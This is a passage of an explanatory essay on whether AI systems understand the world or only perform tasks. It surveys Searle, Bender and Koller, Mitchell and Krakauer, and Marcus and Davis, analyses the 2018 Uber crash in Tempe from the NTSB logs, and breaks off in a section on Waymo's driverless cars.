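# Do AI systems understand the world, or only perform tasks? The common-sense objection and the replies to it

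## The objection and what its critics mean by "understanding"

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand the world, or only perform tasks in it, is an old dispute in computer science and philosophy. Davis and Marcus, in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, trace it to 1959, when John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", pointed out how hard it is to give a machine what people find obvious. Critics have returned to the point with each new generation of systems. They usually argue that a program can be very good at a narrow task, meaning one with fixed kinds of input and output, such as labelling the objects in a photograph, without understanding what the objects are. The common-sense objection is that competence at particular tasks does not amount to a connected understanding of the everyday world. Common sense here means what nearly everyone knows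 about objects, people and events, together with the ability to apply it in new situations.

The main reply is that a system can learn from data which features of a situation matter, and act well on them, without a store of facts about the world. For instance, the philosopher Jacob Browning treats common sense as a skill in *Making Common Sense* (2021), drawing on an idea of John Haugeland's. The objection's supporters do not all mean the same thing by "understanding", so it helps to clarify what the objection claims before judging between it and the reply.

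### The argument in steps

Take the vision software of a driverless car, which draws a box round each cyclist and each car in a camera image and attaches the right word. The case against saying that it understands what it has labelled runs like this:

1. The system labels cyclists and cars correctly in camera images.
2. A system can do that from regularities in images alone, since certain shapes, edges and colours tend to go with the label "cyclist".
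3. Understanding cyclists and cars takes a connected grasp of what they are, what they will do next and why.
4. In unusual scenes the system makes mistakes that nobody with such a grasp would make.

Conclusion: the system does not understand cyclists and cars.

Without premise 4, the argument supports only the weaker claim that correct labels do not prove understanding. To deny that a system understands, a critic has to show that the grasp is missing, and the evidence is nearly always a mistake the system made. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* describes a good example, found by researchers at Cognata, a firm that builds simulators for testing driving software. Image-recognition software working from an ordinary camera mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. A human driver might be startled for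 a moment, but would then see a van with a picture on it.

An opponent of this argument can dispute the definition of understanding in premise 3, which is demanding and which nobody has to accept as it stands. They can also dispute the inference from one or a few mistakes to a general lack of understanding.

The van shows why that inference is unreliable. Most autonomous cars avoid this mistake by carrying several kinds of sensor, and a sensor that measures distance will register a flat panel where a real cyclist would have depth. The extra sensor removes the mistake, but nobody would say the car has now learned what a cyclist is. So the original mistake may have come from a missing measurement rather than a missing concept. Likewise, when a system stops making a mistake, that alone is no evidence that it has gained a concept.

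A cyclist who passes behind a parked car is a harder case, because an extra label won't help. Software that treats each camera frame separately loses track of her, while a person knows she is still there and will come out the other side. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported work at Örebro University in Sweden, where Bhatt and colleagues combined a neural network with explicit common-sense reasoning so that a vehicle would keep treating the hidden cyclist as present until she reappeared. Bhatt described this as learning to understand the world much as humans do. That seems generous for one ability, but the work does suggest that the "connected grasp" of premise 3 has parts, that engineers can supply some of them separately, and that a system lacking one part may have others.

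### Networks, language models and shortcuts

Premise 2 rests on how these systems learn. A neural network is a large set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. To train a network to label images, engineers feed it the brightness values of a photograph, and it outputs a score for each possible label. They compare these scores with the label a person gave the photograph. A training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a great many photographs.

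Whatever a neural network has learned about what a cyclist looks like lies in its weights and in the joint activity of many units. Nobody writes down a rule, and no single unit or sentence stands for a fact. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Explicit world knowledge, by contrast, consists of facts stored as separate statements that a program can read and reason over.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, the network guesses a hidden part of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights according to the error. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, surveyed the dispute over such models in *The debate over understanding in AI’s large language models* (2023), when ChatGPT was a few months old. They describe networks with billions to trillions of weights, trained on large parts of the web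 and on collections of online books. Developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions and reason in steps, and many current models also take in images.

This kind of training favours any method that produces the right answer, which may include a shortcut. A shortcut is a regularity in the data that lets a system answer a test correctly without the ability the test was meant to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a test in which the system reads a short argument and picks which of two statements fits it. One argument is that felons should be able to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the two statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, a language model from 2018, came close to human performance on this test.

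Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the correct choice. The group added altered copies of the items, with one piece negated, so that these words appeared equally often with either answer. BERT's score fell to about chance. Since the altered items removed the cue but still required the same reasoning, this is strong evidence that BERT had relied on the cue in that task. It is not evidence that a network could never do the reasoning.

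Shortcuts can be harder to spot than a stray "not". Mitchell's earlier Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021), discusses one. Given the sentence "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", a language model can identify what "it" refers to merely because "sports car" and "fast" often occur together in text. A person who understands the sentence knows that vehicles are objects that can pass one another, and that drivers with their own purposes steer them.

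Mitchell and Krakauer also worry that networks of this size may find correlations in any test, including correlations no human would notice. They may be right about many tests. But applying this worry to every test would be unfair, because no correct answer could then count as evidence of understanding, while mistakes would still count against the system. To avoid this, a critic has to say what understanding is and what would show that a system had it.

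### Symbols and what they mean

John Searle argued that understanding is knowing what symbols mean, and that running a program can never be enough for it. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't say so, and Schank's program could give answers of that kind.

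Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything the computer does without understanding a word of the Chinese, so he concludes that the computer has not understood anything either. In his phrase, programs have "only a syntax but no semantics". They sort symbols by shape, but the symbols mean nothing to whatever sorts them. Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French better than German, but he holds that the computer, like an adding machine, understands nothing at all.

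One reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still know no Chinese. A defender can say that the man's ignorance is weak evidence, since a process he carries out may have properties he cannot report. Searle then asks why stomachs should not count as understanding too, since under some description they also process information. He is right to ask for a criterion, but his question does not prove that there is none.

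The writer Robert Wright instead challenges Searle's rule book. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he points out that a language model places each word in a space of thousands of dimensions, where words with related meanings lie close together. In a toy version with two dimensions, deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). Searle's rule book contains no such map. Models that also process images connect the word "apple" with the look of an apple.

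Wright declares Searle's argument dead too quickly. Searle had already considered a robot with a television camera, and he answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He also meant his point to hold for any formal procedure, however clever. But Wright does show that much of the room story's force comes from a rule book in which nothing corresponds to restaurants or hamburgers, and a trained network is not like that. This is the strongest short reply to Searle for someone who thinks the right internal structure is enough for understanding, though it won't persuade anyone who shares Searle's starting point.

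Many people are confident in the common-sense objection because of Searle's argument, but the two are different. Searle's argument does not depend on systems making mistakes. The room answers perfectly, so evidence about how well a system copes with the world, such as a crash or a test score, could not count for or against the argument.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a narrower claim that evidence can bear on. Their paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding; Bender and Koller, 2020) separates form from meaning. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to convey. Bender and Koller write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i an intention that e can evoke. Understanding means recovering i when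 given e. For example, "Open the window!" is a string of letters, and the intention behind it concerns a window. Bender and Koller argue that a system that has only ever received strings cannot learn the relation between expressions and intentions, however many strings it receives.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It does well in small talk. When the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it gets by with vague praise, because that followed similar messages in the past. But when she is fleeing from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick. When Bender and Koller tried the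 bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Searle objects to computation as such, whereas Bender and Koller object to training on text alone. Their argument also implies that a system trained only on text will fail a sensitive enough test. The most valuable reply is to the inference that such a system has no link with the world. According to a well-known theory of reference, people today can talk about Napoleon because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to him. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, report the suggestion that a language model joins the same chain through the people who wrote its training text. Critics answer that a real link requires senses or an intention to communicate, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

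Bender and Koller also say that an octopus without meanings would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would follow if memorising were the only alternative, but a network might instead find some of the structure behind the messages. By their own account, the argument does not cover systems that learn from text paired with photographs, or from data that mark how one sentence relates to another. They also allow that the automatic tests programmers attach to their code could supply a partial link to meaning. Many language models of 2026 have had training of these kinds, so a critic who applies the argument to them must say what is still missing.

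### Knowing how things work

Mitchell and Krakauer are less concerned with where a system's words get their meaning than with what the system knows about the things those words describe. They state the narrow-task objection in the form most AI researchers accepted until recently. On this view, face-recognition software does not understand that faces are parts of bodies, or what role facial expressions play in conversation. Driving software does not understand the glances drivers and pedestrians use to keep out of each other's way.

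On this view, such systems lack concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer use the word for internal mental models of categories, situations, events and one's own inner state. These models are connected with one another and include knowledge of what causes what. They let people predict, draw analogies, work out what would have happened if something had been different, try things out to test a guess, and explain themselves. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate growing understanding with the history of astronomy, from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's account of gravity, with each step more compact and closer to the causes. AI researchers use a related term, world model, for an internal structure that represents the state of some part of the world and how that state changes.

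This is more a description of human understanding than a definition we could apply to a machine, and Mitchell and Krakauer concede that nobody has a rigorous definition. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that their survey neither defines understanding nor offers a way to test for it. That paper tries to build a definition from questions, answers and explanations.

Mitchell and Krakauer also supply the best reply to their own argument. Suppose a system has no concepts of this kind, only a vast stock of correlations that let it do everything concepts let people do. "Shortcut" then seems the wrong word, because a shortcut gives right answers without the ability behind them, and this system has the ability by assumption. They suggest that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, might count as having a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

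In a 2022 survey of people working on language processing, 51% of 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer judged that language models lacked the abilities that come with concepts, apart from "limited sparks". They were judging GPT-3, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, so their verdict may not apply to the systems of late 2026.

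The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis are more definite about what a system needs to know. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), they name three basic concepts: time, space and causality. Everyone knows, for example, that an animal's life begins at birth and ends at death, that it is somewhere at every moment in between, and that two animals cannot ordinarily be in the same place at once. A young child seeing a cheese grater for the first time can work out why the holes have sharp edges and which part to hold. Programs in 2019 could name the grater but could not connect its shape with its function. They could also recognise the baseball player Derek Jeter, but could not infer that a picture showing two of him must be fake.

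Their book of the same year, *Rebooting AI*, describes common sense more broadly, as including a rich understanding of how the world works and what can plausibly happen in it (quoted in Trujillo, *A phenomenological reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis’s Rebooting AI*). A system must have this knowledge in a form it can use to reason about new situations. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter that notices the wine glass it is holding is broken. The robot should not pour the wine, but no one can list in advance everything like this that might go wrong at a party.

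The same paper shows how translation can go wrong when statistics stand in for this knowledge. In June 2015 Google Translate correctly translated "The electrician is working" into German with the verb for labouring, and "The telephone is working" with the verb for functioning. But with a few words added, as in "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working", it used the verb for functioning. It made the opposite error with a desk telephone, using the verb for labouring.

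Mitchell and Krakauer leave open how much of human conceptual knowledge is inborn. Marcus and Davis want machines that grasp time, space and causality from the moment they are assembled. That is a claim about how to build a machine that understands, which is separate from their claim about what understanding is. A network that acquired the same knowledge from data and could reason with it equally well would still meet their definition.

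The other reply to them concerns their evidence. In the essay on McCarthy's problem, written around the end of 2024, Davis and Marcus acknowledge that newer models no longer make the particular mistakes they had found in GPT-3 in 2020, but they give new examples. An OpenAI model answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth, and it confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing. They argue that developers can fix any one example, but more keep appearing because nobody has a robust solution.

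This argument is more careful than inferring a general lack of understanding from one odd case, since it rests on a steady supply of failures. But if critics have to search ever longer for new examples, and people begin to fail on those examples too, the same reasoning starts to support the view that the machines understand. Davis and Marcus do not say how rare the failures would have to become.

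### Model-based and ability-based accounts

Critics and defenders could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it understands anything. Huili Chen, Stephen Grimm, Olga Russakovsky and Tania Lombrozo wrote *Machine understanding* to sort out such disagreements. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target and ask people to specify both, but they don't defend a definition of their own. For example, the meaning of "Does the car understand cyclists?" depends on whether "the car" is one image network or the whole vehicle with its maps and other sensors, and whether "cyclists" are visible shapes or people on their way somewhere.

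An account of understanding can be model-based or ability-based. On a model-based account, understanding is something inside the system, such as a correct representation of how things depend on one another. On an ability-based account, it is what the system can do across a suitable range of situations, whatever goes on inside. The choice of account determines how much a given piece of evidence is worth. Good performance may be part of understanding itself on an ability-based account, but on a model-based account it is only evidence of what the system has inside it.

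Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of observed distances for one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. The formula leaves out air resistance, while the table records how things actually fell, so the table can be more accurate for the times it covers. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the items right and EQUATION gets 76%.

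Someone who equates understanding with the test score must rank LOOK-UP above EQUATION, a result few people will be happy with. A model-based account ranks EQUATION higher because EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, which is at best implicit in the table. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that mimics intelligence with a series of look-up tables. Chen and colleagues hold that any account of understanding must at least say what, if anything, such a machine lacks.

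An ability-based account can also meet the demand if it covers more than the one test. For a fall of one and a half seconds, EQUATION gives about 11 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry for that time and gives nothing. If the ability that matters is coping with new cases, EQUATION ranks higher on performance alone, despite its lower score on the test. The two accounts can therefore produce the same ranking for different reasons.

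Both accounts have difficulties. A model-based account has to explain which internal properties matter, and the methods for finding them are still unreliable. It also has to deal with internal structure that doesn't contribute to performance. If a brain scan showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person kept misapplying the law, most of us would hesitate to say that they understood it. An ability-based account has to infer a general ability from a finite set of observed answers. EQUATION's success with falls in a vacuum may show an understanding of falling objects, or only of medium-sized objects where there is no air. An awkward test may also hide an ability that would appear under other conditions, and a familiar one may overstate the ability of a system that developers have tuned to it.

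Either account can add an etiological requirement, which concerns history: the structure or ability must have come about through the right sort of connection with its target. An image classifier may sort pictures into "class 949", and this is a class of strawberries partly because the people who labelled the training pictures were looking at strawberries. In the falling-objects example, the requirement gives no simple ranking of LOOK-UP and EQUATION. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to actual falls on Earth, air resistance included, but this link might support only a narrow understanding. EQUATION's history is unspecified, but its success suggests that measurements shaped it at some point, and its structure could support a claim to understand gravity more widely.

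The remaining requirement is subjective experience. Some philosophers think that nobody fully understands love, or another person's grief, without having felt something similar. This requirement doesn't readily help us choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, and it is hard to apply to any AI system because there is no accepted way to measure experience.

Under this scheme, the critics ask for different things. Bender and Koller require a link to something outside text, which is largely a requirement about a system's history. Mitchell and Krakauer hold a model-based account, as do Marcus and Davis for the most part, but nearly all the evidence these four offer is about performance, so they must defend the inference from a system's errors to its internal structure. Searle fits the scheme least well because he rejects both performance and any internal structure that a program could supply. He thinks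 understanding depends on the physical causal powers of brains or of something equivalent.

The choice of account determines how an investigator would test whether a self-driving car understands cyclists. On a model-based account, the investigator would look inside the system for a structure that links a cyclist to a position, a speed and a likely path, and that influences how the car drives. On an ability-based account, the investigator would present cyclists in situations that were rare in the training pictures, such as behind a parked van, on a poster or wheeling a bicycle across the road, and see whether the car responds sensibly.

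## The 2018 Uber crash: a car that labelled a pedestrian but could not follow her

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Street lamps lit the road, and the software reported no fault in itself or its sensors.

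Most arguments about whether a system understands something rely on guesses about what went on inside it. For this crash, however, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained Uber's logged data and published how the software had represented Herzberg at each moment.

### From sensor reading to steering

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software dealt with anything on or near the road:

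1. It detected an object with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser light), then worked out the object's speed and heading.
2. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.
3. It assigned the object a goal based on the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally got the goal of driving along that lane.
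4. It predicted several possible paths from the goal and the tracking history, which is the record of where the object had been.
5. It planned the car's own movement, and changed the plan if a predicted path crossed the car's.

The problem in Tempe came from the software's rules for assigning goals and predicting paths. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's tracking history, as if a new object had appeared. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", assumed the object would stay where it was, and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's way.

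The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still recognise a pedestrian anywhere, so the headline of Beene and Levin (2019), *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, is a little too strong in saying that the car "wasn't programmed to spot jaywalkers". The software could also predict from a pedestrian's movement that she would cross, but only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

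### The last 5.6 seconds

The log appears in the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The distances below assume a steady 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second. They are slightly too high because the car was slowing for a right turn. The NTSB gives the first distance as 350 feet, or 107 metres.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
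|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 102 m | Other (lidar) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 83 m | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 77 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 75 to 53 m | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 51 m | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | 49 m | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
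| 1.5 | 30 m | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 24 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on its path |

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, but no row of the table shows the software predicting this. After each change of label the software had no history for her, so it usually predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software combined a fraction of a second of history with the goal it assigned to that label. For vehicles and bicycles the goal was to travel along a lane, so it predicted that she would travel along hers. At 1.2 seconds before impact it finally placed her in the car's way, but it was still predicting the path of a bicycle travelling along the car's lane.

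At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had just labelled her "other" again. She was now partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer round her on the right, the direction she was walking. That would have been a sensible plan for a stationary object, but anyone who had watched her for the previous four seconds would have known to pass behind her.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, a pause it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The pause gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over. If the danger was still there, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Braking hard could not prevent it, so with 0.2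 seconds left the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### Could the car have stopped?

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. Uber limited its software to braking at 7 metres per second squared. At 19.7 metres per second, the car needed 19.7² ÷ 14, or about 28 metres, to stop. It had almost four times that distance when its radar first detected Herzberg.

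This estimate of the stopping distance is slightly too short, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. The software needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which raises the stopping distance to about 41 metres. The car was still 49 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. So the car had room to stop until about two seconds before impact. When the software detected the emergency, the car had about 24 metres left and could not stop in that distance under either calculation.

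So the sensors found her in plenty of time, and the failure lay in what the software predicted from their data.

Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, estimated that even late braking could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph before the collision. His estimate used the 1.3 seconds in the NTSB's preliminary report, which the agency later revised to 1.2, and assumes that the car brakes hard almost immediately. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have been going roughly 34 mph when it reached her. The one-second pause mattered, but removing it would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed that limit.

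### The operator and the factory brakes

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

An attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg as early as the radar did, since the car was still coming out of a curve. But by 3.9 seconds before impact, she was 243 feet (74 metres) ahead, where a driver would normally look. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

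Uber had made this lapse more likely. About five months earlier it had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the video from the cameras facing the operators. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automatic system and get worse as the system gets more reliable. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB listed the company's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) reports that prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled the family's civil claim out of court.

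The car came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so a real car might have missed her less often. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing body, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

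The software's predictions created the danger. An alert operator and working factory brakes were the two best chances of escaping it, and either alone could have prevented the death, so it would be a mistake to divide the blame into percentages. The pause in braking probably mattered least, because little could be done by then.

With an attentive operator, the same software error would have been a near miss that nobody outside Uber heard about. The death shows how serious the error was. For the common-sense objection, it matters whether the error came from a lack of understanding, and we can judge that only from the log.

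### What was missing?

A critic can read the log as showing that the software applied labels without any idea of one lasting person who was on her way somewhere. A human driver who couldn't tell whether the shape ahead was a cyclist or a pedestrian would still know that it was the same shape as a moment ago, and that it was crossing the road. The consultancy Guidehouse Insights takes roughly this view of automated driving in general, arguing that AI models do not understand what they perceive. It concludes that developers must add fixed rules, including some substitute for object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight.

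An engineer can reply that the car had everything it needed to follow Herzberg. Its sensors never lost sight of her and measured her position many times over several seconds, but the software ignored those earlier measurements whenever her label changed. This was a bad choice about how to handle data, and Uber could correct it without giving the car any understanding of people.

Uber had corrected this by the time it returned to public roads in December 2018. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also removed the pause in braking, let braking force build up four times as quickly, and found a way to leave Volvo's system on. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that this version recognised Herzberg as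 a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. According to Uber, the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and would not have hit her.

That is good evidence that the fault was specific and that ordinary engineering could remove it. It is weaker evidence about the new rule for tracking history, because the September version contained many changes at once. That version also recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian early on, so the re-run hardly tested what would happen if the labels kept switching. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell urges AI researchers to run control experiments and vary their test items. Here, that would mean restoring the tracking history and changing nothing else, then testing the software on many people with many awkward objects.

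The engineer's claim that the fix added no understanding is also only half right. Keeping the old positions is data handling, but the new goal encodes common sense about people, which is that they cross roads where there is no crosswalk. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training had covered it, but someone still had to write this knowledge about the world explicitly into the software.

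A driver's common sense has to include people who break the rules. Herzberg was crossing where signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and the NTSB thought that methamphetamine might have impaired her judgement. The roboticist Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, mocked the suggestion that the public should learn to behave predictably around self-driving cars, since the cars' great promise was to fit into the streets as they are.

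Uber's car had a world model in the sense used earlier, which critics also tend to overlook. Its software represented the objects around the car and predicted where each would go next, so the critic cannot say that the car had only labels. On a model-based account, the better criticism is that the model was wrong in a particular way, because it made an object's identity depend on its label, and Uber's fix made the model more accurate. On an ability-based account, the fix gave the car the ability to keep following an object whose classification was uncertain.

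The crash gives the critic poor evidence that Uber's car lacked an idea of a person and her purposes, because the car did not need that idea to avoid the pedestrian. Volvo's braking system was much narrower than Uber's, and nobody would credit it with such an idea, yet in simulation it usually saved her.

The engineer's reading explains this crash better. The critic is right that the software did not represent Herzberg as one continuing thing, but this was a small and identifiable gap, and we can infer little from it about what such systems can never do. The critic is also right that closing one gap does not close the next. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a later crash in which a robotaxi from a different company, Cruise, tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her, then acted as if she were no longer nearby, although its sensors were still detecting her.

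### The stop sign on the billboard

Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, makes the critics' point with a less tragic case. A Tesla owner's car kept stopping abruptly at one place for no apparent reason, and he eventually noticed a roadside billboard showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. Futurism identifies the owner as Andy Weedman, who posted about it in April 2021 and then shared a video of the car slowing from 35 mph to a complete stop in the middle of the road. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, the billboard was a reminder to stop for school buses.

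Mitchell calls this a failure of understanding because the car recognised the sign "but not its crucial context". Her general diagnosis, which she reached with Krakauer, is that AI systems lack the internal models people have.

The billboard supports the critics better than the Tempe crash does. In Tempe the labels were wrong and the software threw away useful data. The car that saw the billboard had discarded no such data, and its label was right in that the picture did show a stop sign. Extra sensors would not help as easily as they did with the cyclists on the back of the van, because a real stop sign is flat too. Engineers could train the car to ignore signs on billboards, but Futurism repeats Jalopnik's warning that it might then ignore some real ones.

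A detailed map of the real signs, like the maps Uber made of its test routes, would probably have prevented Weedman's problem. But it would not include the stop sign a worker holds up at roadworks. A driver obeys that sign and ignores the sheriff's because she knows the worker is there, wants her to stop, and has a reason. One owner's video can't prove that no car could learn to tell the two apart, but it suggests a fair test, which is to show a car both kinds of sign on roads nobody has mapped for it.

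## Waymo's driverless cars: safer than people, with odd mistakes

A driver who obeys a road worker's stop sign and ignores the one on a billboard may be using facts she knows about roadworks and advertising, or she may just be good at driving and respond correctly without consulting any facts. The main reply to the common-sense objection is that the second explanation is right. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, provides a very large test of that reply, because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on real roads with nobody at the wheel.

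### Common sense as a skill

According to Browning, the philosopher John Haugeland thought that a sentence or photograph carries only a small part of what people get from it, and that they supply the rest from "general background familiarity" with what it represents. For example, a photograph of a mayoral debate shows people standing behind podiums, while the newspaper article beside it is about policing and personal attacks. Readers see that the two belong together because they know about elections and newspapers. Haugeland argued that machines lacked this familiarity, so they could not describe a picture or imagine a scene from a description.

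By 2021 OpenAI had built two networks, CLIP and DALL-E, that did both to some degree, and Browning asked what this implied for common sense. Haugeland had suggested that a distributed representation stands for a skill, but he had not used this idea to explain common sense, as Browning does. Browning describes common sense as a bundle of skills, each of which picks out what matters for one kind of activity, rather than a store of sentences or a big mental picture that some inner reasoner consults. He points out that when people complain that someone lacks common sense, they usually mean that the person behaves foolishly.

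Browning's main example from AI is driving on a highway. The car has to stay midway between the lane markers, keep a constant distance from the car in front, and check where the nearby cars are before it changes lanes. A network can become very sensitive to the visual patterns that matter for these tasks and ignore the colours of the cars and the chipped paint on the road. It has only a few possible outputs, such as braking or turning slightly left, and the visual pattern usually determines which one is right. So the network learns which patterns call for which response. Nothing inside it looks like a car or describes the road. He thinks people who drive "on autopilot" rely on something similar.

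He also admits that a network learns to separate only situations that were common enough in training to affect its results. These probably include slippery roads and poor visibility, but the network may have no representation of a deer in the road. It will then treat the deer as a generic obstacle and, with luck, brake. Browning replies that brains and pictures leave things out too, which is true. But the deer is an easy case, since braking is the right response to most things a car can't identify. The method does worse when a rare thing resembles a common one but calls for a different response. A stop sign on the side of a school bus looks like any other stop sign, but a driver who stops, looks both ways and carries on has broken the law.

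Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who mocked the idea of training pedestrians to suit self-driving cars, made a more radical form of the argument earlier, in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). He built mobile robots in layers, each connecting sensors to movement. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer kept a central description of the room. Brooks thought such descriptions hindered a robot, which did better to look at the world again than to consult a model of it. Browning, by contrast, accepts that a skilled network represents its surroundings and disagrees with the critics only about the form of the representation. If Brooks was right about cars as well as small robots, a good driverless car should not need a map or a list of the objects around it.

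### How Waymo's cars represent the road

The purest test of the skill reply would be a car with a single network that turns camera images into steering and braking, a design engineers call end-to-end. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company rejects this design in its pure form because it is hard to find out how such a network reaches its decisions.

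Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what the company uses instead. One network combines readings from cameras, lidar and radar over time. It produces explicit objects with their attributes, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that carry information nobody has put into words. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* adds that the network splits a scene into dozens of objects, including fire hydrants and traffic cones.

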